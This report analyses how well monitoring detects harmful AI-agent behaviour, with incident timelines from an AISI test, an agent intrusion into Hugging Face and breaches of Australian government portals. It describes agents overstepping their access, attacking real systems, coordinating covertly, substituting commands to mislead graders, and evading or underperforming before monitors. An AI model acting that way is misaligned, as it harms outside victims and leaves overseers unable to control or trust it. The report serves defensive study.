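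*Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) also separates attacks that succeed from attacks that succeed covertly. With the most effective kind of planted text on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 50% of attacks succeeded and 42% did so covertly. A detector that screened incoming text greatly reduced the number of successes, but some of the attacks that got through were still covert.

Dingeto and Leeney, who work for the software company StackOne, tested the detector they had built for their benchmark. It reduced attack success by 75 to 77 percentage points on three model families. It flagged none of the real harmless examples and 0.2% of the synthetic ones. By contrast, a detector that Hu and colleagues tested flagged 85.53% of harmless tool descriptions.

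Anthropic tested Opus 5 with and without probes, detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 programming scenarios. When the model could reason before acting, 0.56% of attempts succeeded without probes and 0.18% with them. The number of scenarios with at least one success fell from 13 to 4. Anthropic had optimised the attacker against earlier models, so one optimised against Opus 5 and its probes might do better.

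In the most direct test of whether monitoring withstands evasion, OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors. Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without the internal monitors catching it. It was also less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which some of the monitors read. Astra is therefore harder to monitor than Sol, although it is also harder to hijack. This evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide, and Astra broke fewer security restrictions than Sol overall. Still, a monitor tested on one model may not work as well on the next.

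Published measurements of time to detection are much scarcer. One of the clearest comes from a test that went wrong.

### When the test attacks real people

In July 2026, AISI was testing how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

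In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI's security monitoring raised an alert on the morning of the 28th, when it detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour, but detection had taken up to about three days. Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline from AISI's technical report covering 34.5 hours of the main attack. It shows a member of the public warning that the code is malware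 while the agent is still defending it, so an outsider had recognised the danger before AISI stopped the run.

The alert came from general security monitoring. AISI had no monitor on the evaluation itself, and it accepts that one could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. The agents used access that AISI had deliberately given them, which is why Willison found the outcome unsurprising. Scientific American also reports that they did not break out of their sandboxes. A sandbox that protects only the tester's own systems leaves other people's systems on the internet unprotected.

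Faulty test design also contributed. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task by permitted means. Other agents misbehaved even with correct instructions, though AISI hadn't told any of them not to use the internet in this way. It is unclear whether the agents understood the people were real.

Access to the open internet also meant that the runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and working accounts that later agents found and reused. The rate of 10 in 122 runs is therefore a poor estimate of how often such behaviour would occur, even under the same conditions.

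AISI is adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that each task is solvable as intended. It will also require a specific justification for internet access. But tests on a closed network may not show what a capable agent could do with real websites and services, so AISI is trying to keep its tests realistic within tighter limits.

A test of the office assistant needs much less access to the open internet. The test network can host copies of supplier websites and the server that stands in for the attacker's, and block all other outgoing connections. The testers should reset the machines and memory between runs, and someone who can stop the run should watch each one. That person needs an alarm separate from the monitoring under test. Otherwise, if the monitoring misses an attack that reaches a real system, the testers will miss it too.

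## What monitoring caught and missed in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks entered Hugging Face's production systems and took credentials and private data. Both companies had security monitoring, and their accounts show whether it caught the harm in time.

### The warnings in order

Most of the dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The entry for the June training run comes from a conference talk that Willison (2026) summarises in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The last column shows calendar days from 11 July, when the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems.

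| Date | Signal | Who saw it | What followed | Days from the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission and leave each other messages on a server that supplies software packages | An internal OpenAI team | On 11 June OpenAI starts training a new model with access to a package server of the same kind | 46 before |
| 27 June | A port sweep, in which a program contacts many machines to see which accept connections | OpenAI's monitoring tool, then its responders | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop | 14 before |
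| 5 July | An alert after agents overload the package server | OpenAI's monitoring systems, then its responders | OpenAI rebuilds the server and resumes hacking evaluations on 7 July | 6 before |
| 11–13 July | Related signals from several Hugging Face systems | Hugging Face's detection software, then its security team | The team cuts off the attackers' network access | 0–2 after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by unidentified AI agents | The public, including OpenAI | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its own data | 5 after |
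| 19 July | Unusual identity-related calls | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Responders start stopping the runs | 8 after |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service | OpenAI's responders | The companies connect their cases | 9 after |

OpenAI made the connection while trying to warn Hugging Face. When it asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials OpenAI had found, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of an intrusion into its own systems. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the outside account the agents had used for storage.

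OpenAI took about nine days to detect the attack on Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July came nearly six days after that attack had ended, and it was about a different attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI lists no alert of its own between 5 and 19 July, so its monitoring apparently missed the Hugging Face intrusion altogether.

An OpenAI team saw the unauthorised internet access at about the time it began, but OpenAI did not learn until 55 days later that its agents had attacked another company.

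### Why the early warnings changed so little

The monitoring tool caught the port sweep on 27 June, and responders correctly traced it to agents working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. They also found that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. Agents in a hacking evaluation are expected to probe computers, so the alert may have looked like authorised work, as most of Snowflake's flagged sessions turned out to be. But the agents had given themselves administrator access to the package server on 26 June, and OpenAI didn't discover this until 5 July.

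On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI revoked credentials, blocked the routes the agents had used and rebuilt the server. It believed this had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). But just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, and that afternoon they set up a new message board.

OpenAI acknowledges that, at the time of the rebuild, the detection and response leaders did not know about the message board or why its messages mattered. The responders to the June alert had found the board eight days earlier. If someone had linked the two alerts, the outage would have looked like part of a continuing pattern, and closing one set of routes would have seemed less likely to end it.

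The logs also contained failed calls, which David C recommends watching for. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, 35 hours before one succeeded. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked another agent, which then found a way around them. These failures were evidence that agents were still looking for a way out.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning (chain of thought), but it had focused them on internal coding agents instead of research runs. The agents that caused the incident therefore ran where this monitoring was weakest.

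OpenAI's later analysis suggests that runs on previously unsolved tasks and runs with larger reasoning budgets deserved the most attention. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had not been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. A company with few reviewers could start by reviewing long runs in which the agent is stuck.

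### Five and a half hours on 19 July

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC and was the kind of outcome-based alert that Elastic recommends. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes later.

The agents made considerable progress in between. By 14:43 they had read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for credentials, including some belonging to its security monitoring tool's sensors. At 15:59 they took control of a machine underlying the package server, and at 16:48 they created an administrator account. Responders deleted that account about eight hours later.

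OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used the sensor credentials. Still, an attacker with a monitor's credentials may be able to interfere with the monitor, so they shouldn't be stored where the monitored agents can reach them. A slow response also gives the attacker time to look for these credentials.

### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a two-step detection process. First, a language model picks out likely signals from the constant stream of mostly harmless events that security software produces from the company's machines and networks. The system then looks for connections between those signals, and in July these connections revealed the compromise.

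For example, a data-processing machine might open an unusual file, one of its credentials might be used from a new address, and a program with high privileges might start on another machine. Each event could be innocent, but an innocent explanation for all three together would be much harder to find. Linking events this way also works for a company that, like Hugging Face, can't see the attacking agent's instructions or reasoning.

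Connecting weak signals is especially important when an attacker makes thousands of failed attempts. Hugging Face says that most of the agents' actions failed, according to extracts from its technical timeline that skybrian posted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The successful route was hidden among these failures while the agents kept trying new routes.

OpenAI dates the first disclosure of data from a Hugging Face production machine to 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and the agents' first command on such a machine to 16:07 that day. The last recorded action was at 14:14 on Monday 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* places that action after the security team cut network access, so the team had acted within 57 hours and 36 minutes of the first disclosure and 46 hours and 7 minutes of the first command. These times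 don't establish when the first alert was raised or how long it took someone to act on it.

Summaries of the timeline differ on what went wrong. noze reports that several security tools produced signals but nothing connected them during the attack. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, reports that the system did connect them but failed to raise the alert's severity and page the on-call team. Hatagale's version fits better with Hugging Face's own disclosure, which says the attack was detected by connecting the signals, and it implies that staff weren't alerted quickly enough.

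### Reconstructing 17,613 actions

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay, counts 17,613 attacker actions in about 6,280 clusters. According to noze's daily totals, 7,677 of the actions occurred on 11 July, an average of more than five a minute. At one minute per action, an analyst would need over seven working weeks to read all 17,613.

Much of the evidence came from the attacking agents' own logs. The agents had taken over a third-party code-testing service and used it as a base, and Hugging Face's responders retrieved some of the logs from that service while stopping the intrusion. According to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), investigators matched those logs to individual commands and to the submissions that had carried them, then compared these with records from Hugging Face's own machines.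 Investigators would have had less evidence if the agents had deleted their logs.

The agents had also split up, compressed and encrypted much of the data they moved. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered after working out the encryption key. Even when logs are complete, a simple search can therefore miss much of the damage.

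Hugging Face used language models for much of this work, and says they did in hours what would normally take days. It first tried commercial models hosted by their developers, but the analysis required sending them large amounts of real attack code. The developers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hatagale identifies the commercial models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

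The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Running it on their own machines also kept the attackers' data and any stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model in advance, in case their usual model refuses to help during an investigation.

OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's reconstruction, according to Fortune (2026), so agreement between the two companies isn't fully independent confirmation. *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article in SC Media, adds some outside evidence. A security firm's automated monitoring recorded 544 items in two public repositories where the agents were storing tools and stolen files, and retrieved 510 of them. The recording covers about eight and a half hours of an attack that lasted more than four days.

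### Would a second model have caught it?

After the incident, OpenAI tested Codex's auto-review system on records of some of the runs. Auto-review normally uses a second model to check tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, and it blocks risky calls or asks the user to confirm them. OpenAI reports that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested run.

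If that is right, every tested run would have raised at least one alert, and probably several. This is encouraging for detection, because a responder needs only one good alert to start investigating. It is less reassuring for prevention, because the agents shared what they learned, so one unblocked action could have helped many other runs. An unattended evaluation also has no user to ask for confirmation, so someone would have to decide in advance what the system should block.

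OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. It chose the runs knowing they contained an attack, and it doesn't report how many it tested or how many harmless actions auto-review flagged. False alarms are a particular concern in a hacking evaluation because much of the permitted work looks dangerous. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have repeated the test.

OpenAI also argues that the classifiers protecting its public products would have flagged the high-risk answers in ExploitGym as unsafe. This is weak evidence that they would have detected the intrusion. OpenAI had turned such classifiers off because they interfere with the test, and a classifier that flags the assigned hacking can't show when an agent has started attacking a real company.

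OpenAI says that the chain-of-thought monitoring it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been early enough to prevent the intrusion if the team had stopped the runs. However, OpenAI revised and expanded this monitoring after the incident, when its developers already knew what had happened, so the claim doesn't show how well the system would recognise a different kind of attack.

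### METR's findings

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, conducted an outside investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined over 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs, including the agents' unedited reasoning.

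About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message. One wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but took part anyway.

These findings make OpenAI's claim about reading chain of thought more plausible. The agents often put the evidence in plain words, so a monitor wouldn't have had to infer the whole plan from a few ambiguous commands.

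A monitor that reads only commands might have had more trouble, because some agents found a way to make their transcript show one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found successful substitutions, all small in scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a more reliable record than those transcripts. A company can check for this problem by comparing the agent's transcript with a separate log of what the computer ran.

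The agents were trying to deceive the scoring software, which they believed would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI hadn't included that check. If agents knew that a real monitor was reading their commands, some might put similar effort into evading it, and OpenAI's tests on old runs can't measure whether they would.

The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, also disagree with OpenAI about the motive: OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks, while the investigators conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The motive matters for placing tripwires, since an agent interested in the scorer might ignore a fake answer key.

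The investigation has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and they warn that these agents were often unreliable. Their data lacked a small share of the relevant activity. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

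Their investigation focused on 7 to 13 July and didn't cover OpenAI's response or its planned fixes. They hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims. Their work is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it doesn't confirm that auto-review or the newer monitors would have caught them.

### New rules for stopping a run

OpenAI is extending chain-of-thought monitoring to training and evaluation runs of its most advanced models, and eventually wants to cover every run in which a model has tools. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the run. If the paged teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

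If applied to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, these two limits would have required a pause by 13:03. That is 1 hour and 40 minutes before OpenAI says the 956 secrets were stolen, and 4 hours and 34 minutes before responders began stopping the runs. OpenAI describes the rule for monitors that read chain of thought, so this example assumes that it would also cover alerts from the security monitoring tool.

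The rule also changes what happens when responders are unsure. On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false to continue the run, and they couldn't have done so because they had already confirmed the activity was real. But the rule would have applied only if someone had classed a port sweep as severe enough to page the teams.

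To address that problem, OpenAI is defining which behaviour requires escalation and who can order a pause. The planned criteria for escalation include attempts to get around security boundaries and unauthorised coordination between runs. Either criterion would have covered what OpenAI staff saw in May. OpenAI is also adding sensors to individual machines and automated tests of whether its controls work.

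Some of this still depends on people following instructions. The 30-minute notification is a goal, and OpenAI is still developing tools to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers a page. OpenAI doesn't say how often the monitors raise false alarms. If there are several false alarms a day, staff will be under pressure to dismiss alerts quickly or to give very few of them the highest severity.

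Hugging Face says it has changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The company's disclosure includes no deadline for what the responder must do next. Weekend coverage would have mattered at both companies, because the agents spent the weekend of 11 and 12 July moving through Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI's alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends.

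## Who detected the other known incidents, and how late

Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion before OpenAI did, although OpenAI was running the agents. The table covers five other incidents, four of which involve AI agents. The fifth, the tj-actions compromise, hit build pipelines, the automated jobs that test and package software, but it is the clearest case of an incident first detected through a flagged outbound call. The last column gives the time to detection.

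| Incident | First harmful action | First signal | Who noticed, and from what record | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tj-actions | 14 March 2025: attackers add malicious code to a shared build tool | A build job contacts an unexpected destination | An outside security company, from network traffic | Same day |
| GTG-1002, an espionage campaign | Date not published | Sustained attack activity | Anthropic, the model provider, from its view of Claude use, in mid-September 2025 | Unknown |
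| Intrusion recorded by Sysdig | 10 May 2026, 18:23 UTC: an attacker breaks into an exposed server | Not published | Sysdig, a security company, from recorded commands | Unknown |
| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June 2026: an OpenAI agent gets into non-public files | A review of old runs | OpenAI, which ran the agent, from its records of those runs | 54 days |
| New South Wales parks service | June 2026: an OpenAI agent collects non-public fire statistics | A review of old runs | OpenAI, from its records of those runs | Three to four months |

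None of the public accounts shows a victim noticing first, although Sysdig may have owned the machines in its case. Software watching live traffic detected the one incident that was caught quickly. OpenAI found the two that went undetected for a long time only because a different incident had prompted it to search its old records.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model had difficulty finding the figure and took actions nobody had authorised. The model tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public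 website run by the agency Services Australia, and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It used this access to retrieve internal files and credentials and to write files to the server. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

This session should have been easier to judge than a hacking test, because looking up published statistics doesn't require writing files to a government server. A second model comparing the agent's actions with its task would have had plenty of evidence. OpenAI found the breach only in August, while searching earlier runs for other organisations its agents might have affected.

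Services Australia had also missed the breach. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it. Other agencies may have had relevant evidence in their logs. Cybernews' *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system* cites a report by the broadcaster ABC that hundreds of agents spent almost a week trying different tactics to get data from the Institute of Health and Welfare. Repeated failed attempts like these are worth an alert even when the access controls hold, as OpenAI says they did there.

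Emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November 2026 show when the later stages happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the timeline of these stages in Australian time, which puts the breach early on 19 June.

| Event | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has documented the incident internally | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
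| Services Australia's security team reads the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The team confirms the flaw, and the agency takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 92 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84 days from 18 June, the date of the breach outside Australia. OpenAI sent the email to an address for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day and which also received hoaxes. The flaw stayed open for 88 days after the breach, and anyone else who found it in that time could have used it.

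OpenAI's first account of the damage also seems to have been wrong. OpenAI said in its email that the review had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September repeated this. By the end of the month, OpenAI's public statement listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. A victim that relies on the operator's reading of the logs can therefore underestimate which credentials it needs to replace. Services Australia checked its own logs against OpenAI's account, but the briefing went out before it had finished.

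In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response. It reported the next case much faster. OpenAI learned on 29 September that an agent had collected non-public fire statistics from the New South Wales parks service, and it notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, on 1 October. But the state government believes the access took place in June. If so, detection took between 91 and 120 days. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, which reproduces an ABC News report, attributes this discovery to OpenAI's wider review of its models' past behaviour.

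That review is still turning up cases. By 25 September, OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. The models' activity included bypassing access controls, using exposed passwords and keys, and posting messages on public wiki pages. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentions a notice about a sixth Australian government site.

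A victim that notices an incident may be unable to tell whose agent was responsible. Digital Trends' *OpenAI reveals another Australian government data breach caused by its AI agent* describes an apparently unsuccessful attempt on Library and Archives Canada, reported at the start of October. Researchers thought the tactics closely resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but there was no proof. The operator's records could settle such a question, so operators have good reason to search them when an outsider asks.

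### An attack split into ordinary requests

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes GTG-1002 to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers ran their own agent rather than hijacking someone else's, and told Claude that they worked for security firms doing defensive tests.

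Their software divided each intrusion into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The office-assistant attack posed the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Here, even a monitor that read a whole session might have seen only one job, so detecting the plan could require linking sessions, accounts and targets.

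Anthropic says that the sustained activity of the attack eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. A provider can easily notice such activity, but the same attackers might have gone unnoticed for much longer if they had worked slowly against one target.

The detection delay can't be calculated because Anthropic gives no start date. Some attack work lasted several days, but part of it could have happened after detection, because Anthropic spent another ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it identified them. The attackers had already entered some organisations by the time Anthropic detected them. Detection may still have limited the damage, and it allowed Anthropic to warn organisations that might not have known about the attack.

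A model provider can see attacks on many victims at once. However, Anthropic could see only how Claude was used, which is an incomplete and sometimes misleading record of what happened on the victims' machines. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. An investigator who believed the transcripts would have overcounted the thefts, so investigators also need the victims' own logs to confirm the damage. Anthropic doesn't state whether any victim's monitoring had raised an alert.

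### Sixty-nine minutes in May

Sysdig's case has the most detailed timings, but no detection time is given. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an attacker who broke into an internet-facing copy of marimo, a programming tool with a known flaw, at 18:23:44 UTC on 10 May. Thirty seconds later, the attacker was searching the machine for credentials. At 19:26:31 the attacker began using one of the stolen cloud keys, which provided a login key for a second server. By 19:32:23 the attacker was copying several tables from an internal database. The attack took about 69 minutes up to that point, although Clark's summary puts it at under an hour.

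Clark infers from the commands that a language model was choosing them as it went. One block began with a note in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do." Another requested a table of credentials that doesn't exist in the application the attacker seemed to expect. The commands also trimmed and separated their output, as if another program had to read it. A careful human programmer might do some of these things, but Clark's argument depends on all of them appearing within 113 seconds. The argument is persuasive, though no evidence from the attacker's computers confirms it.

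More than an hour passed between the search for credentials and the first use of a stolen key. If reading those files had raised an alert at once, a team working to OpenAI's two new 30-minute limits would have had to act by 19:24, about two minutes before that first use. An attempt to use a decoy cloud key at 19:26:31 would have given only five and a half minutes' warning before the attacker began copying tables, which is enough time for an automatic block but probably not for a person to respond.

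Blocking suspicious addresses would have been little help, because the attacker sent 12 requests to the cloud service from 11 addresses in 22 seconds. Like Elastic, Clark recommends alerting on outcomes, since an agent can write different commands for every target. Elastic and Sysdig both sell software that does this.

Clark doesn't report when Sysdig first noticed the intrusion or whether the machines were decoys. The case shows that a good recording can reveal how an agent worked, but not that monitoring detected the agent in time to stop it.

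### An outbound call that gave the attack away

GitHub Actions lets software projects run automated jobs, often using components that other people maintain. More than 23,000 repositories used one such component, tj-actions/changed-files. In March 2025, attackers changed its code so that it collected passwords and keys from the memory of the machine running the job. No language model was involved, and the jobs followed fixed scripts.

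*Harden-Runner detection* (Sharma, 2025) reports that a monitoring product from StepSecurity flagged the compromise when an unexpected destination appeared in a job's network traffic. The destination was a GitHub text-sharing service, from which the malicious code downloaded a script. StepSecurity says it recognised the call as unusual because it had recorded the normal traffic of thousands of runs. The public advisory, OSV's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3*, also credits the detection to this outbound call.

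The exact delay is uncertain. Esler (2025), in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*, dates the malicious change to 16:57:45 UTC on 14 March. BeyondMachines' *Supply chain attack compromises popular GitHub Action used by over 23000 organizations* puts the first detection at 16:00 UTC, nearly an hour before the change. At least one time must be wrong or refer to something else, but the sources agree that detection came on the first day.

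The call that raised the alert didn't carry any secrets. The malicious code printed them in the job's log, which anyone could read if the project was public. A filter looking for passwords in outgoing traffic would have missed the theft. An allowlist that blocked the download would have prevented it, because the code relied on the downloaded script to find the secrets. The incident supports controlling destinations more strongly than it supports inspecting content.

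Outbound monitoring's detection of the build-job incident is weaker evidence about LLM agents, because a build job contacts much the same destinations every time and a new one stands out. A new destination is less unusual for the office assistant, which visits whichever supplier's website the morning's mail requires. Outbound monitoring also made the first detection in the UK AI Security Institute's test runs, but took up to about three days to do so.

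### The cases nobody found

We can't tell from these five incidents how often agents cause harm or what share of cases monitoring detects, because any table of known incidents omits the undetected ones and overrepresents those that are easiest to detect.

Suppose there are 100 incidents, half noisy and half quiet. If defenders detect 60% of the noisy ones and 4% of the quiet ones, the public could learn of 30 noisy incidents and 2 quiet ones. About 94% of known incidents would then be noisy, compared with half of all incidents. GTG-1002 may be an example of this bias, because its sustained activity led Anthropic to it.

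Detection also probably takes longer on average than the known delays, because a list compiled in 2026 can't include a breach from June 2026 that takes a year to detect. If OpenAI or another developer finds more old cases, their delays will be longer than those in the table.

Companies also choose what to publish. StepSecurity, Sysdig and Anthropic each had a commercial reason to describe something they had caught, and they have less reason to publish the attacks they missed. Their detailed evidence is still useful, but even a provider that publishes a lot may describe only a few cases fully. Malpedia, a malware reference library, attaches 37 group labels to Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, and a label alone doesn't show how or when Anthropic found the group.

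OpenAI's disclosures have a different bias. They were embarrassing, so they are unlikely to exaggerate how quickly OpenAI detected its agents. But the Medicare and New South Wales cases came from the same company's review, so they aren't independent examples of how operators perform. A developer that never searched its old runs would have no such cases to report. At the Australian hearing on 6 October, Anthropic said that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. That finding is more informative than silence, but it covers only one country's government. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 also took most of the unsanctioned actions in the UK test runs, so OpenAI's longer list isn't good evidence that only OpenAI's models behave this way.

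### Is exploitation still mostly a research demonstration?

Hostile users have run agents against real organisations, as GTG-1002 did. Agents have also entered other people's systems without an attacker directing them, as in the Medicare and Hugging Face cases. Both problems are established and have had real victims, so the claim that researchers, not criminals, are still responsible for most exploitation of agents is only partly right.

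The claim has more support for indirect prompt injection. None of the five incidents began with planted text that an agent obeyed, and EchoLeak has no known victims. The attack rates researchers report come from staged attempts, so they don't measure how many real attackers have succeeded.

But the victims of an injected agent are also the least likely to find out. When OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, OpenAI and one other organisation had records of it, and OpenAI had to tell the other organisation. When a planted email leads a company's own assistant to leak a contract, the company may be the only one with a log. If it discovers the leak, it may have good reasons to keep quiet.

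Counting planted instructions on web pages or in emails would measure attempts, many of which could be jokes, tests or attacks that every agent ignored. Confirming harm requires connecting a particular instruction to what a particular agent did next. The most useful new evidence would come from searching ordinary companies' old agent logs, as OpenAI searched its old runs, for sessions in which an agent read an outsider's text and then made a request that the user's task didn't explain.
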